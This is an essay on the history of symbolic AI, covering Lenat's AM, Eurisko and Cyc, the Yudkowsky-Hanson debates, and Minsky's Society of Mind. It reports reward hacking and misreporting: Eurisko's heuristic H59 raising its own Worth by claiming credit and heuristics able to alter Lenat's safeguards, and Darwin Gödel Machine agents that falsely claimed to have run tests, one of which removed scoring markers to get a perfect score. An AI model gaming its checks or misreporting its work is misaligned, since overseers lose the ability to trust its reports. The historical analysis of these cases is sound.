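The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with fast, unarmoured ships. One of its general rules, that the right choice is usually close to an extreme but not quite at it, had survived the change. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

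Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, and Lenat did not claim that it had learned anything about naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before.

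### How much was Lenat's work?

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent. The program ran for about 1,300 hours. Every twelve hours or so, he read through its results, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked, which amounted to roughly a hundred rounds of human selection. He wrote that Eurisko had produced all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, and that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

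The division is only an estimate, and a run without Lenat's weeding would have tested it. His own account also contains a reason to lower the program's share. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar though less extreme fleet, with heavy armour and few large weapons, so at least one rival had found the main idea without Eurisko. But the runner-up's fleet had neither a lifeboat nor a ship to destroy one.

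The human expert had a larger role in circuit design. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reported three experiments that yielded some novel designs and design rules. Eurisko generated an arrangement of materials, worked out how it would behave electrically, and checked whether the behaviour was useful. At first it combined small regions of semiconductor and electric fields, and it soon reinvented the standard transistor and the diode. Lenat explained that both were short expressions in the language he had given Eurisko, and that AM had found primes for the same reason. James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer on the team, judged this level too detailed, and the team moved to paths of conduction.

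The best result was a tiny device with two metal control plates and two channels. One channel conducts if either plate has a high voltage, and the other conducts if either has a low voltage, so a single device computes both OR and NAND ("not both"). About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took about ten times as long as the one for fleets. Among the odder finds, Johnson mentions a memory cell that would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist.

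In elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and judged 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were useful heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat guessed that mathematicians had already exhausted those fields, or that he had organized the program's mathematics too rigidly.

Eurisko also worked on parts of its own code. Lisp has a slow test, EQUAL, for whether two structures have the same contents, and a fast test, EQ, for whether they are the same object. Eurisko found that any two structures that pass EQ also pass EQUAL, and tried running EQ first inside EQUAL. This sped up EQUAL, to Lenat's surprise, and exposed a flaw in that version of Lisp. The program then went through its own code and replaced EQUAL with EQ. A few of these changes made it faster, but most introduced bugs, because two separate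 copies of a list have the same contents but are not the same object.

### The critics of AM

In August 1984, Ritchie and Hanna published a critique of AM in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI researchers too often built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave others nothing firm to build on. They chose AM as their example because its performance was impressive but its methods were obscure.

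Lenat agreed with the general point and many of the details. His thesis had listed 243 rules, but the program contained about 150 pieces of code, some very large, because he had combined several rules into single pieces. He maintained that he had described the control procedure correctly and that only the rules lacked detail, which is a serious concession because the rules determined most of what the program did.

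AM's discovery of primes shows why the obscurity matters. Johnson says a heuristic about extreme cases led AM to numbers with very few divisors. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) credits a different heuristic, which found that some but not most ways of factoring a number consist of exactly two factors. Both accounts may be right about different runs, but few readers could have checked.

Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), published in the same volume as the critique. They repeated that the match between Lisp and mathematics had made AM productive, and asked where the meaning of a program's discoveries lies. The question is fair, because AM produced lists of identical symbols that Lenat, not the program, named "Numbers".

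Ken Haase of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined how AM had made those lists. AM had a rule for making things that were alike in one respect identical. When applied to lists of the same length, the rule replaced every member with the symbol T, so any list of three things became T, T, T. The rule recognized only a few simple changes to lists, and a row of identical symbols gave it nothing further to work on, so AM could use it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program stalls unless it can feed its new concepts back into the process that made them.

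Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success as behaviour but a failure of method, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. That is too harsh on Lenat. He spent years on the question, and Haase reimplemented parts of both programs. Lenat's thesis had also reported experiments on AM, including runs in which he made the worth numbers equal, had the program pick tasks at random from the top of the agenda, or removed the concepts of equality.

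### What Yudkowsky knew of it

*The Plan to Singularity* ranks Eurisko above every other AI program. Yudkowsky considered a program's performance promising if it did at least one thing no human had done, and Eurisko had met that standard in games and circuit design. He thought matching Eurisko would be enough for the first stages of his own project.

Yudkowsky had not read the main paper, published in 1983. On 8 December 1999 he told the Extropians list that he did not have it, because the university he had briefly attended did not carry the journal and Lenat had not answered his email. He must have learned about Eurisko from other accounts, which he did not name in his messages of that autumn. Johnson's article and the 1984 paper by Lenat and Brown were both in print, and the achievements Yudkowsky mentions appear in Johnson's article.

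This matters because the missing paper contains the strongest evidence against calling Eurisko a seed AI. A seed AI redesigns itself, but Eurisko's attempts to change its own control procedure had always produced bugs, and its improvements to the rest of its code were few and small. Yudkowsky's one-line summary in 1998 was that rules of thumb which apply to any domain also apply to rules of thumb. Lenat started from a similar assumption in 1976, but the summary leaves out his finding that it didn't work until he changed how the program represented its heuristics.

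Yet Yudkowsky had already explained why such a program would stall. On 5 September 1999 Yudkowsky was discussing another self-improving program, by Mike Perry, and wrote that it had failed for the same reason as Eurisko. A program has a limited set of heuristics, which apply to a limited set of problems and can make a limited set of improvements. Once it has made them, it may run faster, but it can't improve in new ways. He named three weaknesses:

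- **Circularity.** The thing that Eurisko was improving was too similar to the thing doing the improving, and both were too simple. In his own design, which he then called Elisson, the whole mind would improve one domdule at a time, and a domdule works very differently from the whole mind.
- **Scalability.** Extra speed made the chess computer Deep Blue play in a qualitatively better way, but it gave Perry's program only the same results sooner.
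- **Generality.** The heuristics did not cover enough kinds of thing. He thought that thinking about anything at all takes a great deal of special-purpose machinery, as human intuitions about causes and similarity do.

Lenat regarded the similarity as a strength, because one body of heuristics could serve for every subject, including itself. His evidence partly supports Yudkowsky, since the heuristics contained little knowledge of programming and did worst when they edited the program's own control procedure. It also points to a cause that Yudkowsky did not mention, the size of the pieces of code. The same heuristics failed on page-long chunks and succeeded on three-line pieces, although they were just as similar to the code in both cases. Haase gives a third explanation, and all three could be true.

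It is unclear whether Eurisko stalled, at least in the way AM had. Lenat's 1983 paper reports no decline in its success rate and describes plans for further circuit work. The best evidence that it stalled is that Lenat soon turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and that Eurisko produced no further notable results.

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that a thousand programmers would be playing with Eurisko's code if they could get it, and he later blamed the neglect of its methods on the closed source code. Most of the field did neglect those methods, but Haase had shown that a determined programmer could rebuild much of the design from Lenat's publications. Haase's later version dropped Lenat's system of units and slots, so a reader of his work would not have copied Eurisko as it stood.

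### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it and at first couldn't see why it was so valuable. He found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics gained Worth from the success of what they had created, so H59's Worth rose even though it had created nothing.

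Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including his safeguards. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not modify. Eurisko created another heuristic that treated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to delete them. Because this heuristic was also machine-made, it was among the first deleted.

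Eurisko used a number, Worth, to stand for usefulness, and any edit that raised the number survived, whether or not it was useful. This explains H59's behavior without supposing that it wanted credit. *Creating Friendly AI* allows that an AI could malfunction in the same way by coming to value its indicator of success. Yudkowsky relied on the AI to judge such a change by its present goals and reject it. Eurisko could not have done so, because it had no representation of what Worth was for.

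Lenat's protected code resembles the few restraints that Yudkowsky accepted, those that an AI would itself consider sensible. Yudkowsky also proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI whose improvement suddenly accelerates holds back until its programmers catch up. Eurisko had no such arrangement. It ran overnight, and Lenat read the results in the morning. When a user interrupted, Eurisko put the request on its agenda with a very high priority, but another task could still rank higher. Lenat described its promptness as courtesy, which came from heuristics rather than the basic design. This was harmless because the program designed imaginary spaceships and he could turn off the computer.

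### Rebuilding and recovering the program

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed an open-source version. It complained that nobody had confirmed Lenat's results, and asked whether Eurisko might be a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him. Lenat's regular weeding makes this a reasonable suspicion.

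The first objection in the discussion, apparently by Yudkowsky, was that the project could lead to general AI but not to Friendly AI, and that it was good that the code was unpublished. Ten years earlier he had regretted that nobody could get it. A later reply, which another participant identified as his, explained that a Friendly AI must modify itself precisely and therefore needs an exact theory of its own intelligence. Eurisko, by contrast, keeps whatever happens to work. The reply described Eurisko as a first step on a dangerous path but did not claim that Eurisko itself was dangerous.

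Others in the discussion thought the fear was absurd because AI could do so little at the time. One argued that humanity needs better software to survive on a crowded planet, so discouraging ambitious programs was the greater risk. The post's author soon read Lenat's papers and reported that half an hour was not enough to work out the main loop. The 1983 paper describes the three nested loops but gives hardly any of the code.

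The source code for AM and Eurisko turned up in November 2023, soon after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives*, the programmer White_Flame describes searching for some file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis. The search led to Lenat's old Stanford files in a public archive, which had been password-protected while he was alive. The files also include material for Traveller.

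A user called seveno4 then ran Eurisko in a modern version of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp that Lenat had used, "with almost no changes", according to White_Flame. seveno4's *EURISKO*, an online copy of the code, includes instructions for doing the same. This settles whether a working program existed, but it does not show that the program's successes can be repeated. The Traveller results also depended on Lenat's choices each morning and on what the program had accumulated over months, and his working copy from that time may be gone.

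The recovery of Eurisko's code has not yet attracted the thousand programmers Yudkowsky expected, though he made that prediction twenty-five years earlier. White_Flame doubted that anybody would extend the code without completely redesigning it.

### Language models that edit programs

Lenat listed the conditions in which a program like Eurisko can make discoveries. People should have explored the field very little, and there should be far too many possibilities to check one by one. The program must also be able to test its ideas by running or simulating experiments. He added that a simulator limits what a program can discover. For example, one based on Newton's physics might lead it to Newton's laws but never to Einstein's.

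AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works under much the same conditions. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the well-known method of 1969. Lenat's Eurisko used the same loop, but its edits made sense only if the code came in small labelled pieces. A language model can make sensible changes to long, ordinary code because it has learned from a huge amount of human programming.

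The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to a seed AI. It keeps a collection of coding agents, each a program that gives a language model instructions and tools for editing and testing software. The system chooses an agent, has it alter its own code, and tests the altered version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on one set of tasks had risen from 20 to 50 percent.

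Yudkowsky's charge of circularity doesn't fit AlphaEvolve well, since a very large language model is improving a small program quite unlike itself. But the model stays the same throughout, so the gains come from using it better. AlphaEvolve did speed up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, on which it runs, and this cut their training time by about one percent. The time saved doesn't make the next model more intelligent.

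Zhang and colleagues also saw behavior like H59's. Their agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests, so the researchers scored them by checking for special markers in the record of each agent's actions. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The researchers caught it because they had kept a history of every change.

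## Cyc and the argument against hand-coded symbols

Lenat left Eurisko for Cyc, a project to write down by hand the common sense that people leave unstated. He had concluded that Eurisko learned slowly because it knew so little. Yudkowsky, who ranked Eurisko above every other AI program, thought Lenat was wasting his talent on Cyc. In his view, no quantity of typed-in facts would amount to knowledge.

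### Why Lenat wanted the facts first

Lenat recalled in WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994) that in about 1983 nearly every branch of AI was stuck because its programs had no common sense. Expert systems did well within their specialty but made absurd mistakes outside it. Lenat's favourite example was a medical program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty old car.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, explained why learning programs hadn't solved the problem. People learn something new by finding something similar that they already know and noting the differences. Children make mistakes this way, such as asking whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car, but the method works because people know so much. A system can learn more this way the more it already knows, and a program that starts with a few hundred facts has almost nothing to compare new things with.

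They illustrated this with an analogy between medicine and war. A program that has matched bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons might have a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no matching medical rule. It could then propose one and make most of the substitutions itself. In 1985 this was a hope, since the project had barely started.

In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) estimated that Eurisko held about 10,000 pieces of knowledge and a six-year-old child about a billion. He saw two ways to close the gap. Researchers could work out everything that evolution builds into a newborn, put it in a machine with a suitable body, and raise the machine for years, including kindergarten. Lenat chose the other way, which was to "prime the pump" by typing in the tens of millions of things that a newspaper writer assumes every reader knows.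 After that, the program could learn as a pupil does, from graded reading and from questions.

Cyc had about half a million entries at that point. Lenat expected ten times as many by the middle of 1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, when he thought letting the program learn would take less effort than typing in entries. His joking answer to the question in his title was September 1, 1994.

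### What an assertion looks like

Most of Cyc's assertions are too obvious for an encyclopedia. Lenat (1995) gave examples in *CYC*: people have to be awake to eat, you can usually see their noses but not their hearts, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

Writing such things exactly is slow work. When Lenat's team came to encode the fact that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, they found six things it could mean. The wings might be short against a ruler, for example, or shorter than those of other water birds. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of water birds. The team gave each meaning its own slot in the record for grebes, so the entry read:

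```
Grebes
  relProportionPartsDescription: (Wings (size Small))
```

Slots are awkward for a statement such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, so the team later moved to an extended form of predicate calculus, the standard language of formal logic. In the later notation, the following lines state that trees are plants and give a rule for using such statements. (Cyc also puts a short prefix on each constant.)

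```
(genls Tree-ThePlant Plant)

(implies (and (isa ?X ?KIND) (genls ?KIND ?LARGER))
         (isa ?X ?LARGER))
```

Here "genls" means "is a kind of", "isa" means "is an example of", and a name that starts with a question mark can stand for anything. If somebody enters a particular oak as an example of a tree, the program matches ?X to the oak, ?KIND to tree and ?LARGER to plant, and concludes that the oak is a plant.

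Nearly every common-sense statement has exceptions. People can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, yet a surgeon can see a patient's heart, and nobody can see a nose in total darkness. Lenat's team therefore placed each assertion in one or more contexts, which set out the assumptions it depends on, such as adequate light. Vampires can exist in a fictional context but not in the everyday one without contradiction. A microtheory is a set of assertions, within its own context, that covers one topic, such as one way of reasoning about time.

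Within a context, most assertions in Cyc hold by default. At first each one had a number for how certain it was. But dozens of people were making up these numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and a difference in the fourth decimal place could decide which rule prevailed. The team dropped the numbers, and Cyc now collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. Wang's NARS avoids this problem by calculating its numbers from evidence.

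A general reasoning method would be far too slow for a language as expressive as Cyc's, so the team wrote specialized methods for common kinds of inference, about two dozen by 1989. They accepted that Cyc would sometimes miss a conclusion that followed from its contents.

By 1995, after about a hundred person-years of work, Cyc had roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered assertions. This was far short of the 50 million entries that Lenat had planned in 1989 to reach by 1994, though he may have counted "entries" differently then. He wrote that the switch from hand entry to learning was approaching. The plan depended on this switch, because at 10,000 assertions per person per year, entering the billion that a six-year-old knows would take 100,000 person-years.

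### Renaming every token

Yudkowsky objected mainly to tokens such as Tree-ThePlant. Their English names made the program look as if it had concepts, when the reader was supplying them. Renaming the tokens, as in Yudkowsky's example of a hamburger that became G0025, removes the English words.

He applied the test to Cyc in December 2008, in a blog debate with Hanson that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). This time he asked what the program could still do after the renaming. Deep Blue plays just as well if its programmers call a knight G0025. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and check simple sets of axioms for consistency, but that the rest was "fake knowledge".

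This second version underrates Cyc's reasoning. If someone renames every token consistently, the rule above still leads from the oak to the plant, so Cyc's inferences survive as well as Deep Blue's moves do. But Deep Blue's move wins or loses a game on a real board, while Cyc's conclusion that G0311 is a G0025 is useful only to somebody who has the old names. Cyc's tokens are about trees because of the people who type and read them.

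Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action, and that replacing every word a person speaks or hears with a random one would leave that person unable to converse too. That is true, but the person could still climb a tree. The test therefore counts against the claim that Cyc understands trees, but not against Cyc as a reference work, since a reference work needs readers anyway.

Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could recover the meanings is also too strong for a large net. Hamburgers and chairs have different links, so someone with a second net that still had its names could look for matching patterns. In 2017 Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues did something similar with whole languages. Using separate English and Spanish texts, their program represented each word by the words that tend to occur near it, then matched the patterns in the two languages without a dictionary.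 It chose the right translation for about 80% of common words. Relations between words evidently carry a good deal of meaning, though the program needed a second language for comparison and huge amounts of text.

### An expert system for addition

Yudkowsky worked out his comparison with stored sums in some detail. A team that doesn't know how a computer adds tries to build "Artificial Addition" by entering facts: two and two make four, twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. A 32-bit number has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so the full list needs

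2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries.

A real processor stores none of these sums. It represents 21 as 010101 and 16 as 010000, adds the columns from the right with carrying, and gets 100101, which is 37. Each column has only eight cases, because the two digits and the carry can each be 0 or 1. The processor can add any two 32-bit numbers by applying the rules for those eight cases to each of the 32 columns, instead of looking up one of eighteen billion billion stored sums.

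In the imaginary world, philosophers would discuss the "number grounding problem", futurists would blame earlier failures on slow computers, and volunteers would type in sums over the internet. By 2002, real volunteers were entering common-sense statements that way through the Open Mind project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was "to some extent" unfair, because it can't prove what caused AI's failures and because the arithmetic system would be better than a semantic net. A Martian could discover addition from the regularities in the table of sums, but a semantic net leaves out several levels, so the Martian would have nothing to work back from.

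The analogy is also unfair to Cyc, which isn't a table of cases. Lenat said that Cyc had about a thousand occupations. One assertion made any two of them probably independent unless one was a kind of the other, and it replaced about a million separate assertions such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Hanson defended Cyc similarly in 2008, doubting that anybody there would deny that general principles are better than long lists of particulars.

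But Lenat's estimate of tens of millions of entries already assumed general rules wherever they were possible. Arithmetic reduces exactly to eight cases, while common sense, written as rules, needs defaults and contexts almost everywhere. Yudkowsky answered, as with Lakoff and Johnson's journeys, that someone who can picture a body doesn't need a separate statement that the heart is out of sight. His case is strongest for spatial facts like this one. It is harder to see what picture would replace a statement that people sign contracts or resent being lied to.

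### What programmers can build in

For Yudkowsky, the second-worst error in AI was failing to distinguish what programmers can hardwire from what a machine must learn. Human evolution hardwired the parts of vision that deal with edges, shading, depth and colour, because those regularities were always there. The visual cortex contains nothing about butterflies, so a person forms that category by seeing some. Yudkowsky also warned against confusing a visual modality, which does the seeing, with a microtheory of vision, which contains statements about seeing.

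A person who learns the category "butterfly" also gains memories of particular butterflies, an association with other things that flutter, and a pattern that combines with "blue" to give an image of a blue butterfly. Yudkowsky expected a hand-written butterfly-recognizer to lack most of this, even if its programmer understood the levels perfectly.

He named two further dangers of giving an AI ready-made knowledge, opacity and isolation. Opacity means that the AI's own processes may be unable to change or extend what a programmer put in. Isolation means that the AI gets an idea without the things it would have had to learn first or the related ideas it would have learned at about the same time. A program given only the statement "glass is fragile" lacks the related experience a child probably has, such as hearing the crash and seeing somebody sweep up the pieces.

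Lenat had partial answers to two objections to hand-coded symbols. He refused to let anyone enter a property such as LaysEggsInWater until Cyc had eggs, water and the other ideas it involved. This made the early years harder, but he reported that each new fact later took less work because the ideas it needed were already there. To reduce opacity, the 1985 design gave every kind of slot its own record in the knowledge base, so that the program could reason about its own notation. The design took this idea from Eurisko, though not the heuristics that edit themselves, whereas Yudkowsky wrote that Cyc apparently did not reuse the ideas developed in Eurisko.

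However, these answers only add more tokens. "Water" in Cyc is just another name with links to other names, so the reply about isolation succeeds only if the renaming test fails.

Yudkowsky allowed some hand-made concepts, since a young AI might need them to get started. But he wanted programmers to make them with tool versions of the AI's own concept-forming processes, and he wanted the AI to replace them as early as possible. His plan resembles an approach that Lenat considered and rejected in 1989, in which researchers build in what evolution built into humans and the system learns the rest from experience. Yudkowsky's AI would have gotten its early experience from a simulated billiard table. In 2002 nobody had a working system of this kind to compare with Cyc and its million assertions.

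### Hanson and the lesson of Eurisko

Yudkowsky had praised Eurisko, but on 10 September 1998 Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that he had ignored the main lesson Lenat drew from the program. In Hanson's account, Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson asked how anybody could read Lenat on Cyc and get another impression.

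Yudkowsky answered the same day, "Lenat's wrong." He said Cyc had failed all its major goals and was making little progress. He allowed that common-sense knowledge might be important, but said it "obviously" couldn't take the form of a semantic net. He thought Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones.

Cyc was years behind Lenat's timetable, so the remark about its progress was fair. Yudkowsky wrote "obviously" in place of an argument that he did not publish until 2002. By then Cyc had moved beyond a plain semantic net to predicate calculus, but his complaint about empty tokens applies to both.

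The quarrel resumed in 2008, after Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had built Eurisko before he "started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied with a post called "I Heart Cyc". He took Lenat's lesson to be that architecture, the overall design of an AI, is overrated. On this view, AIs learn slowly because they know little, and researchers had been too comfortable starting each project from nothing. Hanson argued that anyone who thought Lenat had created the best AI so far should take his conclusion seriously. He acknowledged many complaints about Cyc, including its language-like notation and its secrecy, but said any large project has to make disputable choices. He also thought Cyc still held too small a fraction of common sense to give much hope of human-level AI soon.

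Yudkowsky answered this by comparing Cyc with a chimpanzee. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in order, but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Yet a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Cyc also lacked probabilistic reasoning, any theory of decisions, and the ability to sense or act. Hanson pointed out that computers already do many things that chimpanzees can't. He argued that researchers should develop whatever weak ability is most likely to lead to stronger ones, though nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was that ability.

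Their disagreement about Cyc was part of a larger one. If intelligence needs millions of separate pieces of knowledge, a single cleverly designed project is unlikely to get far ahead of all the others, as Yudkowsky feared one might. Such a lead is more plausible if intelligence mostly needs the right architecture.

Hanson's appeal to Lenat's judgement justifies considering the lesson but is weak evidence for it. Lenat had seen a program learn slowly and blamed its lack of knowledge, but a faulty design could have produced the same result, and he had not tested one explanation against the other. Hanson also predicted that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, builders of serious AI would import Cyc's knowledge, because no other source came close to it in size and scope. Language models instead get their knowledge from ordinary text.

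### A net that builds its own links

Goertzel's Webmind lay between the two positions, since its agents added their own links to its semantic net. Learned links deal with opacity because a system can alter links it made itself. They also reduce isolation because each link comes with whatever else the system extracted from the same data.

Webmind did less well on grounding. A node for a pattern in share prices connects directly to the prices, so it needs no English name, but a node for "hamburger" that came from reading text connects only to other words. Yudkowsky, who called semantic nets "poisonous to AI research", asked for more grounding than this. Webmind also avoided Cyc's need for a large staff to type in knowledge, but it was very hard to tune.

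### How Cyc ended up

Cyc began at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved to its own company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described how a firm called Lucid planned to sell Cyc's abilities. Lucid was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a certain heart operation, and the program was supposed to explain step by step why it had chosen each one. Other firms sell similar services without a store of common sense.

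Liu gave the harshest assessment in *Cyc* (2025). He found no evidence that 40 years, 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years had produced general intelligence, and he thought the company's secrecy had made matters worse. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu's finding that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

Thirty million is within the "tens of millions" that Lenat had thought would be enough for Cyc to begin learning mostly by itself. Such counts are loose, and Lenat distrusted them, but Cyc seems to have reached that size without beginning to do so. This is the best evidence against his thesis that a large hand-built base would set off learning. It does not refute the weaker claim that an intelligent machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*,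 agreed wholeheartedly with that claim, though he never managed to use Cyc in his own work.

Lenat was wrong about how machines could get the knowledge. In 1995 he compared "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence ending "because they advocated violence". A reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell whom "they" means, and Lenat wrote that statistics about words could not settle it. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model further on such puzzles, and it answered about 90 percent of a standard set correctly. They warned that accidental clues in the sentences may inflate such scores, but later models also do well.

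In July 2023, a month before Lenat died, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining language models with hand-coded symbolic systems like Cyc. Their paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explaining its reasoning down to the source of each fact. They argued that language models produce what is plausible, which is not necessarily correct. For example, ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

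Logic can mark differences that ordinary sentences hide. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but the Swedes share one king and have different mothers. The two statements have different forms in logic, and Cyc can show each step of its reasoning from them. Under the proposal, Cyc would catch a language model's false statements, and the language model would translate English into Cyc's notation and suggest new assertions. This reverses the 1984 plan, in which people would first build the knowledge base by hand to make learning possible. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus held that somebody still had to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, though he did not expect Cyc to replace language models.

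Pairings of this kind have worked best in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts or rejects every step. The checker can work without common sense because the rules of proof are exact and complete. A checker for statements about police and demonstrators would require much of the common-sense knowledge that Lenat's staff spent forty years entering by hand.

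## Societies of agents, emergence and the psynet model

Marvin Minsky agreed with Lenat that common sense is enormous, but he looked for it in skills more than in statements. *The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986) describes the mind as a large collection of small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. Goertzel also thought that a mind consists of many small active parts. Such a theory must explain how simple parts come to act as one mind, and the two men gave different answers.

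### Building a tower

Minsky called the small processes agents. His main example is a child stacking blocks, under the control of an agent named Builder.

1. Builder turns on three other agents. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End checks whether the tower is high enough.
2. Add turns on Find, Get and Put.
3. Find depends on See, which has to recognize blocks of any colour or size, even half-hidden ones. Get uses Move and Grasp, and Put uses Move and Release.
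4. Each of these turns on further agents, down to those that control single muscles.

None of these agents can build a tower on its own, and Builder is only a few switches. Yet someone who watches the whole group from outside sees a skilled builder. Minsky called a process an "agent" when considering it as a working part, and a group of agents an "agency" when considering what it achieves. A driver treats the steering wheel as an agency that turns the car, while a mechanic treats it as one agent that turns a shaft.

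Minsky made it a rule to replace any agent that had a complicated job with a group of simpler agents. Otherwise his theory would resemble the nineteenth-century "chess-playing machine" that had a man hidden inside. He added that a list of the agents is not enough, because Builder, his agent for building block towers, works only if the right agents turn each other on.

Builder began as a real machine. In the late 1960s Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer, which built with children's blocks. This took several years and hundreds of small programs. The camera alone could rarely make out a block's shape, so the machine also had to use knowledge about which objects were likely. Even the rule against taking blocks already in the tower was hard to program. Singh (2003), in *Examining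 the Society of Mind*, traces the theory to this experience.

Builder, an agent in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, has an advantage over Cyc's tokens because it controlled a robot. If somebody renamed Grasp as G0025, the robot's hand would still pick up the block. But the robot covered only a small part of what the book tries to explain, and many of the other agents are names for programs that nobody has written.

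The agent Wrecker knocks towers down, and it may be ready to do so while Builder is still adding blocks. A compromise, such as knocking down half the tower, would achieve neither agent's goal. Both agents work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. Minsky proposed that the longer two agents conflict, the weaker their superior becomes against its rivals, so the child may drop the blocks and pick up a doll. Singh describes another way to resolve the conflict, in which a manager brings in a third agent that represents the problem differently, so that the two agents no longer conflict.

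### Memory and self-correction

In Minsky's theory, remembering means putting the mind back into part of an earlier state. When a person solves a problem, a K-line (short for "knowledge-line") attaches to the agents that are active at the time. Activating the K-line later turns those agents on again. In an illustration Minsky took from Ken Haase, you smear red paint on your hands before repairing a bicycle, so every tool you use gets a red mark. For the next repair, you start by taking out all the red tools.

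A K-line that restored an entire earlier mental state would bring back details and goals that may no longer apply. Someone who once built a red kite for a birthday, for example, may now want a blue one for a race. Minsky therefore suggested that a K-line attaches firmly to a middle band of agents, and only weakly to those concerned with fine details or overall goals.

He also wanted part of the mind to watch the rest. The A-brain deals with the outside world, and the B-brain deals with the A-brain. When the B-brain detects that the A-brain is repeating itself or is lost in detail, it interrupts the A-brain or pushes it towards a broader view. It can do this without understanding the A-brain's thoughts. Copycat, which keeps repeating its failed attempts, would have benefited from a B-brain, and Metacat has something like one. But a B-brain can get stuck too, and so can a C-brain added to watch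 it.

### A theory without a central principle

Near the end of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky wrote that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". He expected psychology to need hundreds of small theories, compared with perhaps a dozen basic principles in physics. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about physics envy, though he relied more on evolutionary biology, while Minsky relied more on his experience with the robot.

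The robot shows only that no single method available in the 1960s could see blocks reliably. Decades later, neural networks trained by one general method learned to recognize objects far better than the robot's collection of programs did. This weakens the inference that a builder must supply many different mechanisms by hand, but it doesn't refute Minsky's view of the finished mind, because a trained network may still contain many such mechanisms.

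The theory as a whole has had little testing. Singh reports that few people tried to implement much of it, partly because Minsky scattered fragments of the mechanisms through the text. K-lines were the most productive part and led directly to derivational analogy, in which a program faced with a new problem reruns the whole record of how it solved an old one, including the dead ends.

### Actors that make one another

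Goertzel wanted a general principle as well as many specialists. In his psynet model, a mind is made up of actors that can transform, create and destroy one another. Many of them recognize patterns, and Goertzel defined a pattern as a representation of something as something simpler. An actor that recognizes a pattern can create another actor to stand for it, and the new actor then becomes material for further patterns. *From Complexity to Creativity* calls these actors "magicians" because they cast spells on one another.

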